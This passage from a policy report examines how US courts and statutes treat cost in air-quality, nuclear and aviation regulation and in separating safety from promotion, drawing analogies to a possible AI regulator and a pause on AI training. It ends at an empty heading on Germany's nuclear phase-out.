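In July 2026, the Interior Department merged the two offshore bureaus again, less than sixteen years after the 2010 split. Critics said this reversed a key reform made after the disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*), and senior lawmakers warned that it could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Three weeks later, the department proposed changes to its rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. It promised to maintain strong safety oversight but presented the changes as a way to advance "American Energy Dominance" (Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). The 2010 split had not stopped a later administration from putting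 more weight on production.

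## US air quality law: when a regulator may, must or may not count costs

The offshore drilling law's test for suspending operations does not mention cost, so it was unclear how much Salazar had to consider it. US courts have examined the same problem closely under the Clean Air Act, where a few words can determine whether the EPA may, must or must not count costs.

### Limits that depend on health alone

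The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. The limits must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". After the EPA revised its limits for ozone and particles in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued, arguing among other things that the agency should have considered the cost of meeting the limits.

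In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality limits under the Clean Air Act. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the agency must find the highest concentration of a pollutant that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit there. Congress had told the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the act, so the Court would not read that power into a section that left it out. Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", and he thought it would not have put so important a power in modest words like "requisite" when nearly everything else in that part of the act depends on the national limits.

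The challengers also argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed lawmaking power to the EPA. A lower court had agreed, because the agency had not explained how much pollution was too much. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading "requisite" to mean enough to protect health and no more than necessary. It held that Congress need not set the amount itself, although it must give substantial guidance for rules that affect the whole economy. The Court kept this lenient approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about telephone subsidies. So a law telling an AI regulator to restrict training as far as "requisite" to prevent a catastrophe would probably survive the same challenge, even if Congress never specified an acceptable probability of one.

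Scalia added in a footnote that proof that the EPA had secretly considered cost would be grounds for striking down a limit. An official who thinks a limit is too expensive therefore has a reason to present the objection as doubt about the health evidence, and the public may never see the trade-off between cost and health.

### Where cost returns

States can consider costs when they decide how to meet the limits, and can choose the cheapest combination of emission cuts from factories, power plants and other sources. The EPA must send them data on the cost of pollution controls to help them choose. Companies that can't comply may ask the state for an exemption. The EPA can consider whether controls are available and feasible when it extends a deadline, in some cases to as late as ten years after it designates an area as exceeding the limit. Congress can also allow more time, as it did in 1981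 when it let the EPA give steelmakers up to three more years.

In this arrangement, the EPA decides how safe the air must be, and the states look for the least costly way to meet that standard. A cap on the risk that each AI developer may run, like the one the AI Futures Project suggests, would divide the work similarly. An order to halt training is harder to divide because it sets both the level of safety and the means of reaching it. It would leave only the length of the halt and the conditions for restarting to be decided at a later stage.

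### Justice Breyer's reading

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the regulator could not consider cost but disagreed about why. He thought regulators must often consider all of a rule's serious harms to save the most lives, so courts should normally read a statute's silence as permission to consider cost. He made an exception here because the history of the 1970 act showed that Congress had meant to force industry to invent cleaner technology. Opponents had warned that a required 90 percent cut in car emissions could put carmakers out of business, but the catalytic converter then greatly reduced emissions without the catastrophe they feared. Breyer also thought Congress could reasonably have wanted to avoid years of argument over the cost of technology that didn't exist yet, which is difficult to estimate.

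He then explained why a ban on considering cost need not ruin industry. Protecting public health doesn't mean removing every risk, so the EPA can leave trivial ones alone. People call football equipment safe though it carries a level of risk they would not accept in drinking water. The EPA can consider how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, how uncertain the evidence is, and how much risk the public ordinarily tolerates in that setting. It may also consider whether a rule promotes safety overall, since a rule that does more harm to health than it prevents is not "requisite" to protect health.

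An AI regulator with a narrow safety mandate could use the same reasoning to leave small risks unregulated. It could also count deaths caused by a pause delaying a medicine, since these are not financial costs. But people's tolerance of ordinary risks is a poor guide to what risk of extinction is acceptable, because nobody has experience of accepting or refusing such a risk.

### "Appropriate and necessary"

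In 1990, Congress expanded a separate programme for toxic air pollutants such as mercury. The programme covered large factories automatically, but the EPA was to include power plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary" after studying the danger to health. The EPA made that finding in 2000 and reaffirmed it in 2012, when it issued emission limits. It maintained that cost was irrelevant to the finding.

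The agency estimated that the rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year. It valued the benefits of removing the toxic pollutants at only $4 million to $6 million a year, though it could not quantify all of these benefits. The rule would also cut fine particles and sulphur dioxide, which the programme does not cover. Including these side benefits raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

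In *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the EPA. Scalia, again writing for the majority, held that a term as broad as "appropriate" requires the agency to pay at least some attention to cost. He also counted any harm a regulation might do to health or the environment as a cost. The EPA argued that it could consider cost later, when deciding how strictly to regulate, but once it found regulation appropriate, certain minimum limits applied whatever they cost. Scalia compared the EPA's argument to deciding to buy a Ferrari without considering the price because one plans to consider it when choosing the sound system. The Court let the agency choose how to account for cost and did not require it to express every effect in dollars.

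Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the EPA could not ignore cost altogether but thought the agency had considered it for more than a decade. The minimum limits matched what the cleanest 12 percent of similar plants already achieved, and those plants had to make a profit. The EPA had also grouped plants by fuel and technology so that none had to match a very different competitor, and with one narrow exception it had declined to go beyond the minimum. She argued that the EPA could not have measured the cost of the limits accurately when it made its first finding, because it had not yet designed them. The majority replied that the cleanest plants might have been obeying other regulations that took no account of cost, and that savings at a later stage could not justify a rule whose costs were thousands of times its benefits.

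Kagan's objection about timing would be stronger for an AI regulator, which might have to decide whether a model was dangerous before it knew what restrictions would follow. But if the law attached fixed restrictions to that decision, the majority's answer would apply, because the agency could not reduce the cost later.

The power plant rule survived the ruling. The EPA added a finding on cost in 2016, reversed it in 2020 and restored it in 2023, all under the same statute. Much of the disagreement was about whether to count the side benefits, which the Court had left open. A regulator considering a pause on AI would face a similar choice about whether to count any office jobs the pause might preserve, since preserving them would not be the purpose of the order.

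### Statutes that do not mention cost

A third ruling, *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), concerned power plants that kill fish when they draw in cooling water. The Supreme Court held that the EPA could compare costs with benefits but did not have to. None of the provisions at issue in the three cases mentions cost.

| Wording of the statute | Decision it governs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "requisite to protect the public health" | How strict national air limits should be | The EPA may not consider it |
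| "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" | How power plants take in cooling water | The EPA may consider it |
| "appropriate and necessary" | Whether to regulate power plants' toxic emissions | The EPA must consider it |

Under *Whitman*, an AI law that named a specific safety test and didn't mention cost would probably bar the agency from considering cost, especially if other sections of the law told the agency to consider it. The case for exclusion would be weaker in a short law that never mentioned cost. Breyer would let the agency decide whether to consider it. Under *Michigan*, a law telling an agency to impose "appropriate" restrictions would require it to consider cost. Both sides in that case also treated considering cost as the normal rule for expensive regulation, so a legislature that wants a narrow safety mandate would be wise to write one explicitly.

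A statute's wording matters more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. *Loper Bright* ended it, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If a statute didn't mention cost, an AI agency could no longer expect a court to accept its view of whether it could consider cost. The change could also affect how judges review an emergency order. Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion, and the *Loper Bright* opinion cites "appropriate" as a word that does so.

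### An attempt to bring cost back in

In 2024, the EPA lowered its main limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It did so ahead of its regular review, which the act requires every five years. Industry groups and several states sued. After a new president took office, the EPA came to oppose the rule, and in November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to strike it down in *DOJ Motion for Vacatur Chamber v. EPA D.C. Circuit*. The department argued that the EPA had "unreasonably ignored costs" when it chose to begin an early review.

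This argument was meant to avoid *Whitman* by separating the decision to reopen a limit from the decision about how strict to make it, much as *Michigan* had separated whether to regulate from how much. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, denied both the challenges and the EPA's request. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, including its holding that the EPA may not consider the cost and feasibility of an early revision.

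A similar question could arise if new evidence suggested that smaller models were dangerous and an AI regulator wanted to lower a computing threshold early. If its mandate excluded cost from that decision too, the regulator could act as soon as the evidence changed, but companies planning data centres could not rely on the existing threshold.

An agency that cannot use cost as a reason to repeal a limit may still be slow to enforce it, so a safety mandate that excludes cost needs deadlines that outsiders can enforce. In July 2026, a federal court in California gave the EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that break the new soot limit. The Center for Biological Diversity, in *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), accused the agency of "slow-walking" that step.

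### A duty to count jobs

In 1977 Congress added section 321 to the Clean Air Act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It requires the EPA to keep evaluating how the act might eliminate jobs or move them elsewhere. Workers who lose their jobs, or fear they will, can ask the EPA to investigate their case. The EPA must then do so, hold a public hearing if someone asks for one and there are reasonable grounds, and publish its findings and recommendations.

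The last paragraph of section 321 says the section does not authorize the EPA to modify or withdraw a requirement. If an investigation found that a rule would close a steel mill, the rule would still stand. The worker would get a public explanation, and Congress would get evidence it could use to change the law or help the town. Section 321 therefore requires the EPA to estimate economic effects but not to weigh them. Congress took a similar approach in a law on fuel use, which FindLaw reproduces.

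Murray Energy, a coal company, sued in 2014, alleging that the EPA was not doing these evaluations. In *Murray Energy Corporation v. McCarthy* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia ruled that the evaluations were mandatory. The EPA responded that it would need about two years just to devise a method. In January 2017 the court called this response "wholly insufficient, unacceptable, and unnecessary" and said it was evidence of the agency's hostility to the task.

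The Fourth Circuit appeals court threw the case out that June. Citizens can sue the EPA for failing to perform a specific duty, but the judges held that a duty to evaluate continuously leaves the agency too much discretion for a court to supervise (*Murray Energy Corp. v. EPA*, 2017, Justia summary). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, called the ruling disappointing in *Bad Week in Courts for EPA Policy*. Its complaint has some force, because nobody can enforce the duty and the agency may not want to publicise the jobs its rules destroy.

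Congress could avoid this problem in an AI law by requiring a specific report by a fixed date, such as an estimate of job losses within 60 days of a pause, with an update every six months. It could also assign the work to a statistical agency, which would have less reason to hide bad news and already collects employment data.

### What the rules did to workers

Economists have since measured much of what section 321 covers. Counties that exceed a national air limit face stricter rules than counties that meet it. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Michael Greenstone (2002) compared the growth of polluting factories in the two groups, using 1.75 million records from the census of manufacturers. Between 1972 and 1987, the counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others.

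Greenstone warned that this figure is not a national loss, because it includes jobs that moved. If a company moves 100 jobs from a strict county to a lenient one, the strict county loses 100 and the lenient one gains 100, so the gap between them grows by 200 although the country has lost none. A comparison of American and foreign AI companies after a US-only pause would have the same problem. The jobs that moved abroad would be a real loss to Americans, but the comparison would exaggerate it.

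In *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (2013), Reed Walker used records linking workers to their employers to track people whose plants came under stricter rules after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Over the following years, these workers lost an average total of about 20 percent of one year's earnings before the change. Their combined losses were more than $5.4 billion. Those who kept their jobs lost little. Those who had to leave lost much more than the average, and many of them spent time out of work and then earned less in their next job.

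The health benefits were far larger. In a 2011 study under section 812 of the act, the EPA estimated that the 1990 amendments would prevent about 230,000 early deaths in 2020. It valued that year's benefits at about $2 trillion and compliance costs at $65 billion. The workers' total loss was less than 0.3 percent of one year's benefits. The comparison is loose because Walker studied only some of the rules, but even a large error would not make the workers' loss exceed the benefits.

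The gains were so large that the country could have fully compensated every displaced worker and still been much better off. Congress authorised up to $250 million over five years to help workers displaced by the 1990 amendments, less than 5 percent of the losses Walker later found. Most people who breathed the cleaner air paid nothing to the workers who lost their jobs.

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in its analysis of a rule for gas turbines, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. It still estimates what its rules cost industry. Under *Whitman*, this change cannot directly loosen the national air limits, but it can affect any rule for which the EPA considers costs. A reader who sees a cost in dollars beside a benefit described only in words may treat the benefit as zero. An analysis of an AI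 pause could easily have the same fault, since lost investment is much easier to price than a lower chance of catastrophe.

### Whether lost income costs lives

Poorer people die younger, so an expensive safety rule might kill some people by making them poorer. The businesses in *Whitman* argued that a very strict limit could do this by closing whole industries and impoverishing the workers and consumers who depended on them. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "unquestionably true" but said Congress had known about it, noting that Congress had commissioned cost studies and had let the EPA waive deadlines for plants whose operation was essential to public health.

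Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi (1999) estimated in *The Cost-Per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* that every $15 million of regulatory cost leads to about one death. A rule that costs more than that for each life it saves would therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. At that rate, the power plant rule's yearly cost of $9.6 billion would lead to about 640 deaths, while the EPA thought the rule might prevent about 11,000.

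This test matters mostly to agencies that are not allowed to consider costs, because it expresses costs as deaths. An agency that can already weigh costs hardly needs it. Prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, so the cutoff would now be around $30 million per life saved. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so they would reject a rule well before its cost reached that cutoff. In the break-even test for a pause on AI, using the cutoff instead of the $10 million would reduce the required cut in risk by about two-thirds.

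Critics doubt that the conversion of lost income into deaths works. Illness also makes people poor, so the link between income and death overstates the effect of losing income. Money spent on pollution controls also becomes income for the people who make and install them. Short recessions may not raise deaths at all. Christopher Ruhm (2000), in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?*, found that US death rates fell by about half a percent when unemployment rose by one percentage point.

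The evidence is stronger for people who lose long-held jobs. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied men in Pennsylvania who had lost stable jobs in mass layoffs. Their death rate rose by 50 to 100 percent in the year after the layoff and was still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would die a year to a year and a half earlier. These men lost their jobs during a deep regional decline, and electricians leaving a half-built data centre might find new work much faster. Even so, a regulator that wants to estimate deaths from a pause would do better to count lasting layoffs than to divide lost GDP by a fixed sum.

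It is unclear whether an agency barred from considering cost could use such an estimate. Breyer asked whether a rule promotes safety overall, which seems to allow it. Scalia's majority thought cost had too much potential to cancel out the direct evidence on health, which suggests the agency could not use the estimate. Compensation would avoid the legal question and, if lost earnings cause many of these deaths, prevent some of them.

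## US nuclear and aviation regulators: separating safety from promotion

Congress was more explicit about nuclear power and aviation than about the EPA, where courts had to infer from a few words whether the agency could consider costs. It told one agency in each field both to keep the industry safe and to help it grow. It later removed all or part of the second task. For nuclear power, it has since partly reversed that change.

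### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible in the United States and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage it and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the AEC's regulatory work. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back a new industry.

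Critics came to think the AEC was protecting the industry. The worst dispute was over the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core if it loses its normal cooling water. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from government laboratories testified to doubts about these systems. The commission's leaders had played down those doubts.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two agencies replaced the AEC the following January, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in the official history of the split. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. A U.S. Senate committee said the bill was meant to bring scattered energy research together, a pressing aim after the 1973 oil embargo, and to strengthen the regulation of nuclear power. The conflict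 of interest was therefore only part of the motive. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credits the separation of "the regulator from the promoter" with making oversight of the industry credible.

The NRC's mandate was narrower than its predecessor's, but the commission could still consider cost in some decisions. The law requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it decides whether to require more. For example, if a plant needs a stronger pump to be adequately safe, the owner must install it at any price, but if the plant is already adequately safe without it, the NRC can consider whether the added safety is worth the money.

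### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 executive order

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which requires the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to charge developers of advanced reactors lower fees. It also gave the commission a year to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Axios' *What ADVANCE means for nuclear* (2024) called this perhaps the bill's most controversial change.

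The same section of the act required the new mission statement to remain consistent with existing law, including the duty to ensure adequate protection (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Updating NRC Mission Statement*, 2025). In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, Hanson wrote as chair that Congress had not changed the commission's independence or expanded its authority.

World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* prints the old and new versions of the statement. Under the old one, the NRC licensed and regulated nuclear materials "to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". Under the new one, approved in January 2025, it protects health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Read literally, the new wording makes sense only if reactors replace something more dangerous, such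 as coal plants, because an unbuilt reactor can't hurt anyone. Many supporters believe that reactors do replace more dangerous sources.

President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order stated that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It also required the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety, health and the environment. Of the four duties, the act mainly encouraged the NRC to avoid needless cost, while the order required it to weigh economic benefits in its decisions.

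The order also requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate a reactor, and within a year on applications to keep an existing one running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the order enforces these deadlines by capping the fees the agency can collect. The order called for staff cuts but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. It also required the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of harm. In 2021, the commission had rejected petitions to abandon that assumption.

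### What had changed by late 2026

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to rewrite its rules. By early September the commission had nearly finished proposing the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. That left it less than three months to make them final. The largest proposal that summer was a 553-page licensing overhaul, reported by Patel (2026) in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

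The first major reactor rule to become final under the order came in October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported that it lets companies support a commercial application with data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments have tested. Applicants must still explain how their design, site and hazards differ from those of the test reactor.

A week later the NRC changed the hearings in which opponents can contest a licence. Hearings that often took years should now take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases, largely because they will start while staff are still reviewing the application. The standards for a licence stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the commission narrowed the work of its independent committee of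 safety experts to new designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

These three rules change the speed of licensing and who checks the work, but not the required level of safety. It will take years to learn whether the rules make reactors less safe, because companies must first build and run the reactors.

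### For and against the new mission

Supporters argue that the NRC counted the risks of reactors and ignored what society lost without them. Trump noted in the order that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, and that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since then had entered commercial operation. In *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, the Breakthrough Institute argues that the purpose of the ADVANCE Act is to advance the benefits of nuclear energy, and that NRC staff should therefore take those benefits into account.

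The reactor count is weaker evidence than it looks. Utilities cancelled many orders in the 1970s and 1980s because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. In the 2010s, the NRC licensed several reactors that utilities then decided not to build, mostly because gas was cheap. Slow licensing makes reactors more expensive, but faster licensing would not have saved all of these projects.

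Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, said Congress was erasing 50 years of independent safety oversight. He compared the new mission to lax aircraft regulation, which can lead to a crash, and warned that a compromised NRC could allow a meltdown.

Much of the dispute is about the word "unnecessarily". Nobody defends requirements that add cost and no safety, but critics doubt that officials can identify them when they have 18 months to decide and lose fees if they take longer. The order can't lower the legal minimum, since the NRC must carry it out consistently with the law. But the NRC decides what counts as adequate protection, and commissioners who want more reactors may come to think that less protection is adequate. Commissioners also have a personal reason to go along with the order, since Trump dismissed Commissioner Hanson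 in June 2025, three weeks after signing it.

### Aviation after the ValuJet crash

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with a duty to promote the industry it regulated. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. FAA staff had recommended in February that the agency re-examine whether the airline was fit to fly, but the agency had not done so. Critics thought the FAA had let ValuJet cut costs at the expense of safety, and Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to reconsider the agency's dual mandate, according to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*.

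That October, the U.S. Congress passed a law with a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate", which made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce. Previously, the FAA had to consider "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" as in the public interest. Congress deleted "promoting", kept the other two verbs, and added "including new aviation technology", according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. Under another provision, the FAA's head must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

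The congressional negotiators who settled the final text wanted to address "any public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety. They explained that they did not intend the text to require any change in the FAA's organisation or functions. The FAA thus kept a weaker version of its promotional task, ranked below safety, whereas the NRC had lost its promotional work to a different agency.

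### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's Democratic leaders blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty engineering assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's report found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). These cases concerned other features, such as the protection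 of rudder cables from engine debris, so they are evidence of Boeing's influence but did not cause the crashes.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five causes the committee identified. The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work. They know the aircraft better than government inspectors do, but Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of these employees who responded reported feeling potential undue pressure.

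The words about encouraging aviation that remain in the FAA's list of purposes probably did not cause this. The FAA relied on Boeing's staff because it had too few experts of its own and because Congress had repeatedly told it to delegate more. An agency with a narrow safety mandate and the same budget would have needed the manufacturer's engineers too. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of Boeing's employees but did not change the agency's list of purposes. An AI regulator could face the same shortage of experts, since most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them.

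### The cost of grounding the 737 MAX

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix the planes, they could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying. It grounded them on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so. It lifted the order about 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

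By January 2020, Boeing estimated its own losses at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines. The wider damage came later, because Boeing kept building planes it could not deliver, parking about 400 of them, and its suppliers had work for the first ten months. When Boeing stopped production in January 2020, it kept its own assembly workers, but Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages, announced 2,800 layoffs in Kansas. In the Gulf of Mexico, too, the layoffs came at a supplier while the large company kept its skilled staff.

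Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that month that Boeing's troubles could reduce US growth in 2020 by as much as half a percentage point. That seems too high for a whole year. Boeing had been making about 42 of the planes a month. If each sold for around $50 million after discounts, a year's production was worth about $25 billion, or 0.12 percent of US output. Losing that production would lower one quarter's annualized growth by about half a point, which may be where the figure came from. The pandemic then cut demand for aircraft so sharply that nobody can isolate the rest of the cost.

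If each of the 15 crashes had killed as many people as the first two did on average, about 2,600 people would have died. At $10 million a life, preventing those deaths is worth roughly $26 billion, more than Boeing's losses. But most of that benefit comes from the repair, because the grounding prevented only the crashes that would have happened while Boeing was making the repair.

Cost was not a lawful reason to end the grounding. The law lets the FAA issue immediate orders in a safety emergency and certify a design only if it finds that the aircraft meets the safety standards. Boeing therefore had to correct the software, and airlines had to retrain their pilots, before the planes could carry passengers again. The FAA estimated what the repairs would cost airlines, as it usually does, but a high estimate could not have justified letting an unsafe plane fly. The FAA's duty to encourage aviation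 could at most have helped it choose between two equally safe repairs. Some proposals for regulating AI use this system as a model.

### Why an agency with two tasks neglects one

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains the danger of combining tasks. In their theory, an employer pays someone to do two jobs but can measure the results of one much better than the other. A teacher, for example, may be expected both to raise test scores and to encourage curiosity. If the school pays for scores, the teacher spends more time on them and curiosity suffers, even though nobody wanted that.

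The same thing can happen to a regulator. Suppose a nuclear agency has 100 staff: 50 issue licences and 50 look for dangerous faults. Its director considers moving 40 people from safety to licensing. The figures below are invented.

| | Half on each task | 90 on licensing, 10 on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Licences issued each year | 5 | 9 |
| Value of those licences, at $100 million each | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
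| Chance of a catastrophe each year | 1% | 2% |
| Expected loss each year, if a catastrophe costs $200 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Chance that five years pass without one | 95% | 90% |

The move makes society worse off by $1.6 billion a year. But the director can report 80 percent more licences and has a nine in ten chance of leaving after five years without a catastrophe. Congress can't tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk, so it will probably congratulate the director.

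In the simplest version of the theory, an hour on either task is equally tiring, so the worker spends every hour on the task with the higher reward. The employer gets both tasks done only by rewarding them equally. Congress could try to equalize the rewards by punishing the director for any catastrophe, but the punishment would depend mostly on luck, and a cautious person would demand high pay to accept the job. Holmström and Milgrom instead suggest weakening or removing the reward for the measurable task and paying a fixed salary. This works if people will do a reasonable job without a bonus, as most professionals will. The other solution is to give the tasks to different people, so that one can be strongly rewarded for measurable results without drawing the other away from the task that is harder to measure.

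By this logic, a regulator told both to prevent rare catastrophes and to support growth will neglect prevention, at least while nothing goes wrong. Growth is also hard to measure, but approvals and the time they take are easy to count. Fee caps like those in Trump's order make the problem worse because they tie money to speed but not to the faults inspectors find. An AI regulator would be in a worse position than the NRC, because it could count the models it approved and the money companies invested but might have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

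The legal scholar Eric Biber applied this reasoning to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that agencies will systematically do badly on a hard-to-measure goal when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. The US Forest Service, for example, could count the timber it sold much more easily than the wildlife it protected, and for decades it favoured timber.

Biber is less optimistic than Holmström and Milgrom about splitting the tasks. A company can separate two jobs because the owner still decides how much of each to have done. When Congress assigns two conflicting goals to separate agencies, the conflict continues between them, and someone must still settle it. Congress might let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or veto them, and each arrangement gives the goals a different weight. The AEC's history fits this view. After 1975 the Department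 of Energy could promote reactors but not license commercial ones, so supporters of nuclear power took their complaints about the NRC to Congress and the president, which led to the 2024 act and the 2025 order.

The theory also doesn't fit every failure. The Minerals Management Service had a dual mandate, but outside political pressure may have mattered more, and the 737 MAX is a similar case. Separating safety from promotion removes only one of the reasons a regulator might neglect safety.

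### A regulator blamed only for accidents

The strongest reply is that the same theory can also predict a regulator that is too cautious. After an accident, everyone can see the victims and ask who approved the reactor, but nobody can identify the people who died because a reactor was not built. If the public blames a regulator only for what it allows, the regulator will neglect the task whose failures stay invisible.

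Suppose a new reactor would replace a coal plant whose pollution kills 20 people a year. Each year the reactor has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or one death a year on average, so approving it would save an average of 19 lives a year. An official who refuses is unlikely to be blamed for the deaths from coal, but one who approves might face a congressional committee after an accident and lose their career. A safety mandate that covers only radiation strengthens the incentive to refuse, because refusal then appears to fulfill the mandate. Trump made this argument in the 2025 order, in which he accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm to health from substitutes such as fossil fuels.

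Economists have made the same argument about drug approval for decades. Both predictions can be right about the same agency at different times, because politicians notice delays when years pass without an accident and danger after one happens. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly after the first crash despite its own estimate of the risk, then grounded it for 20 months after the second. This contrast is what one would expect if the FAA was trying to avoid blame, though the long grounding doesn't prove excessive caution, since engineers kept finding further problems to fix.

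The reply is weaker for the worst catastrophes. Officials are cautious from fear of blame only if someone would survive to blame them, and a director who expects to leave in five years may not fear blame for a disaster in fifteen. Fear of blame gives officials no more reason to guard against human extinction than against a disaster that kills a few thousand people, although extinction would be far worse.

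### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Two studies have estimated the deaths that can result from shutting down nuclear plants as a precaution. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Within fourteen months, Japan had shut down all its reactors, which had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions.

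Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Electricity prices rose much more in some regions than in others because utilities had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. They found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities held 28 percent of the population, so the same rate across the country would mean about 4,600 deaths.

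For comparison, they cited estimates of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and 130 eventual deaths from radiation. They concluded that the shutdown had caused more deaths than the accident.

The shutdown's benefit was a lower chance of another accident, which that comparison doesn't measure. If another accident would have killed about as many people as the first, the shutdown had to prevent more than three accidents in four years to save lives overall. Japan had suffered one in about four decades, so the shutdown still falls far short of that threshold. Another accident would also have done a great deal of other harm, including the loss of evacuees' homes.

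The death toll is uncertain. Fuel prices were high in those years, so closing reactors caused only part of the price rise. The government also urged people to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), found that these campaigns raised deaths too, mainly on very hot days when people used less air conditioning. These deaths add to the total harm from the shutdown but make it harder to isolate the part due to prices. Neidell and his colleagues did not count deaths from the extra air pollution.

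Many of these deaths were avoidable even with the reactors closed. If people died because they could not afford heating, the government could have saved lives by paying part of their bills.

### Germany's phase-out

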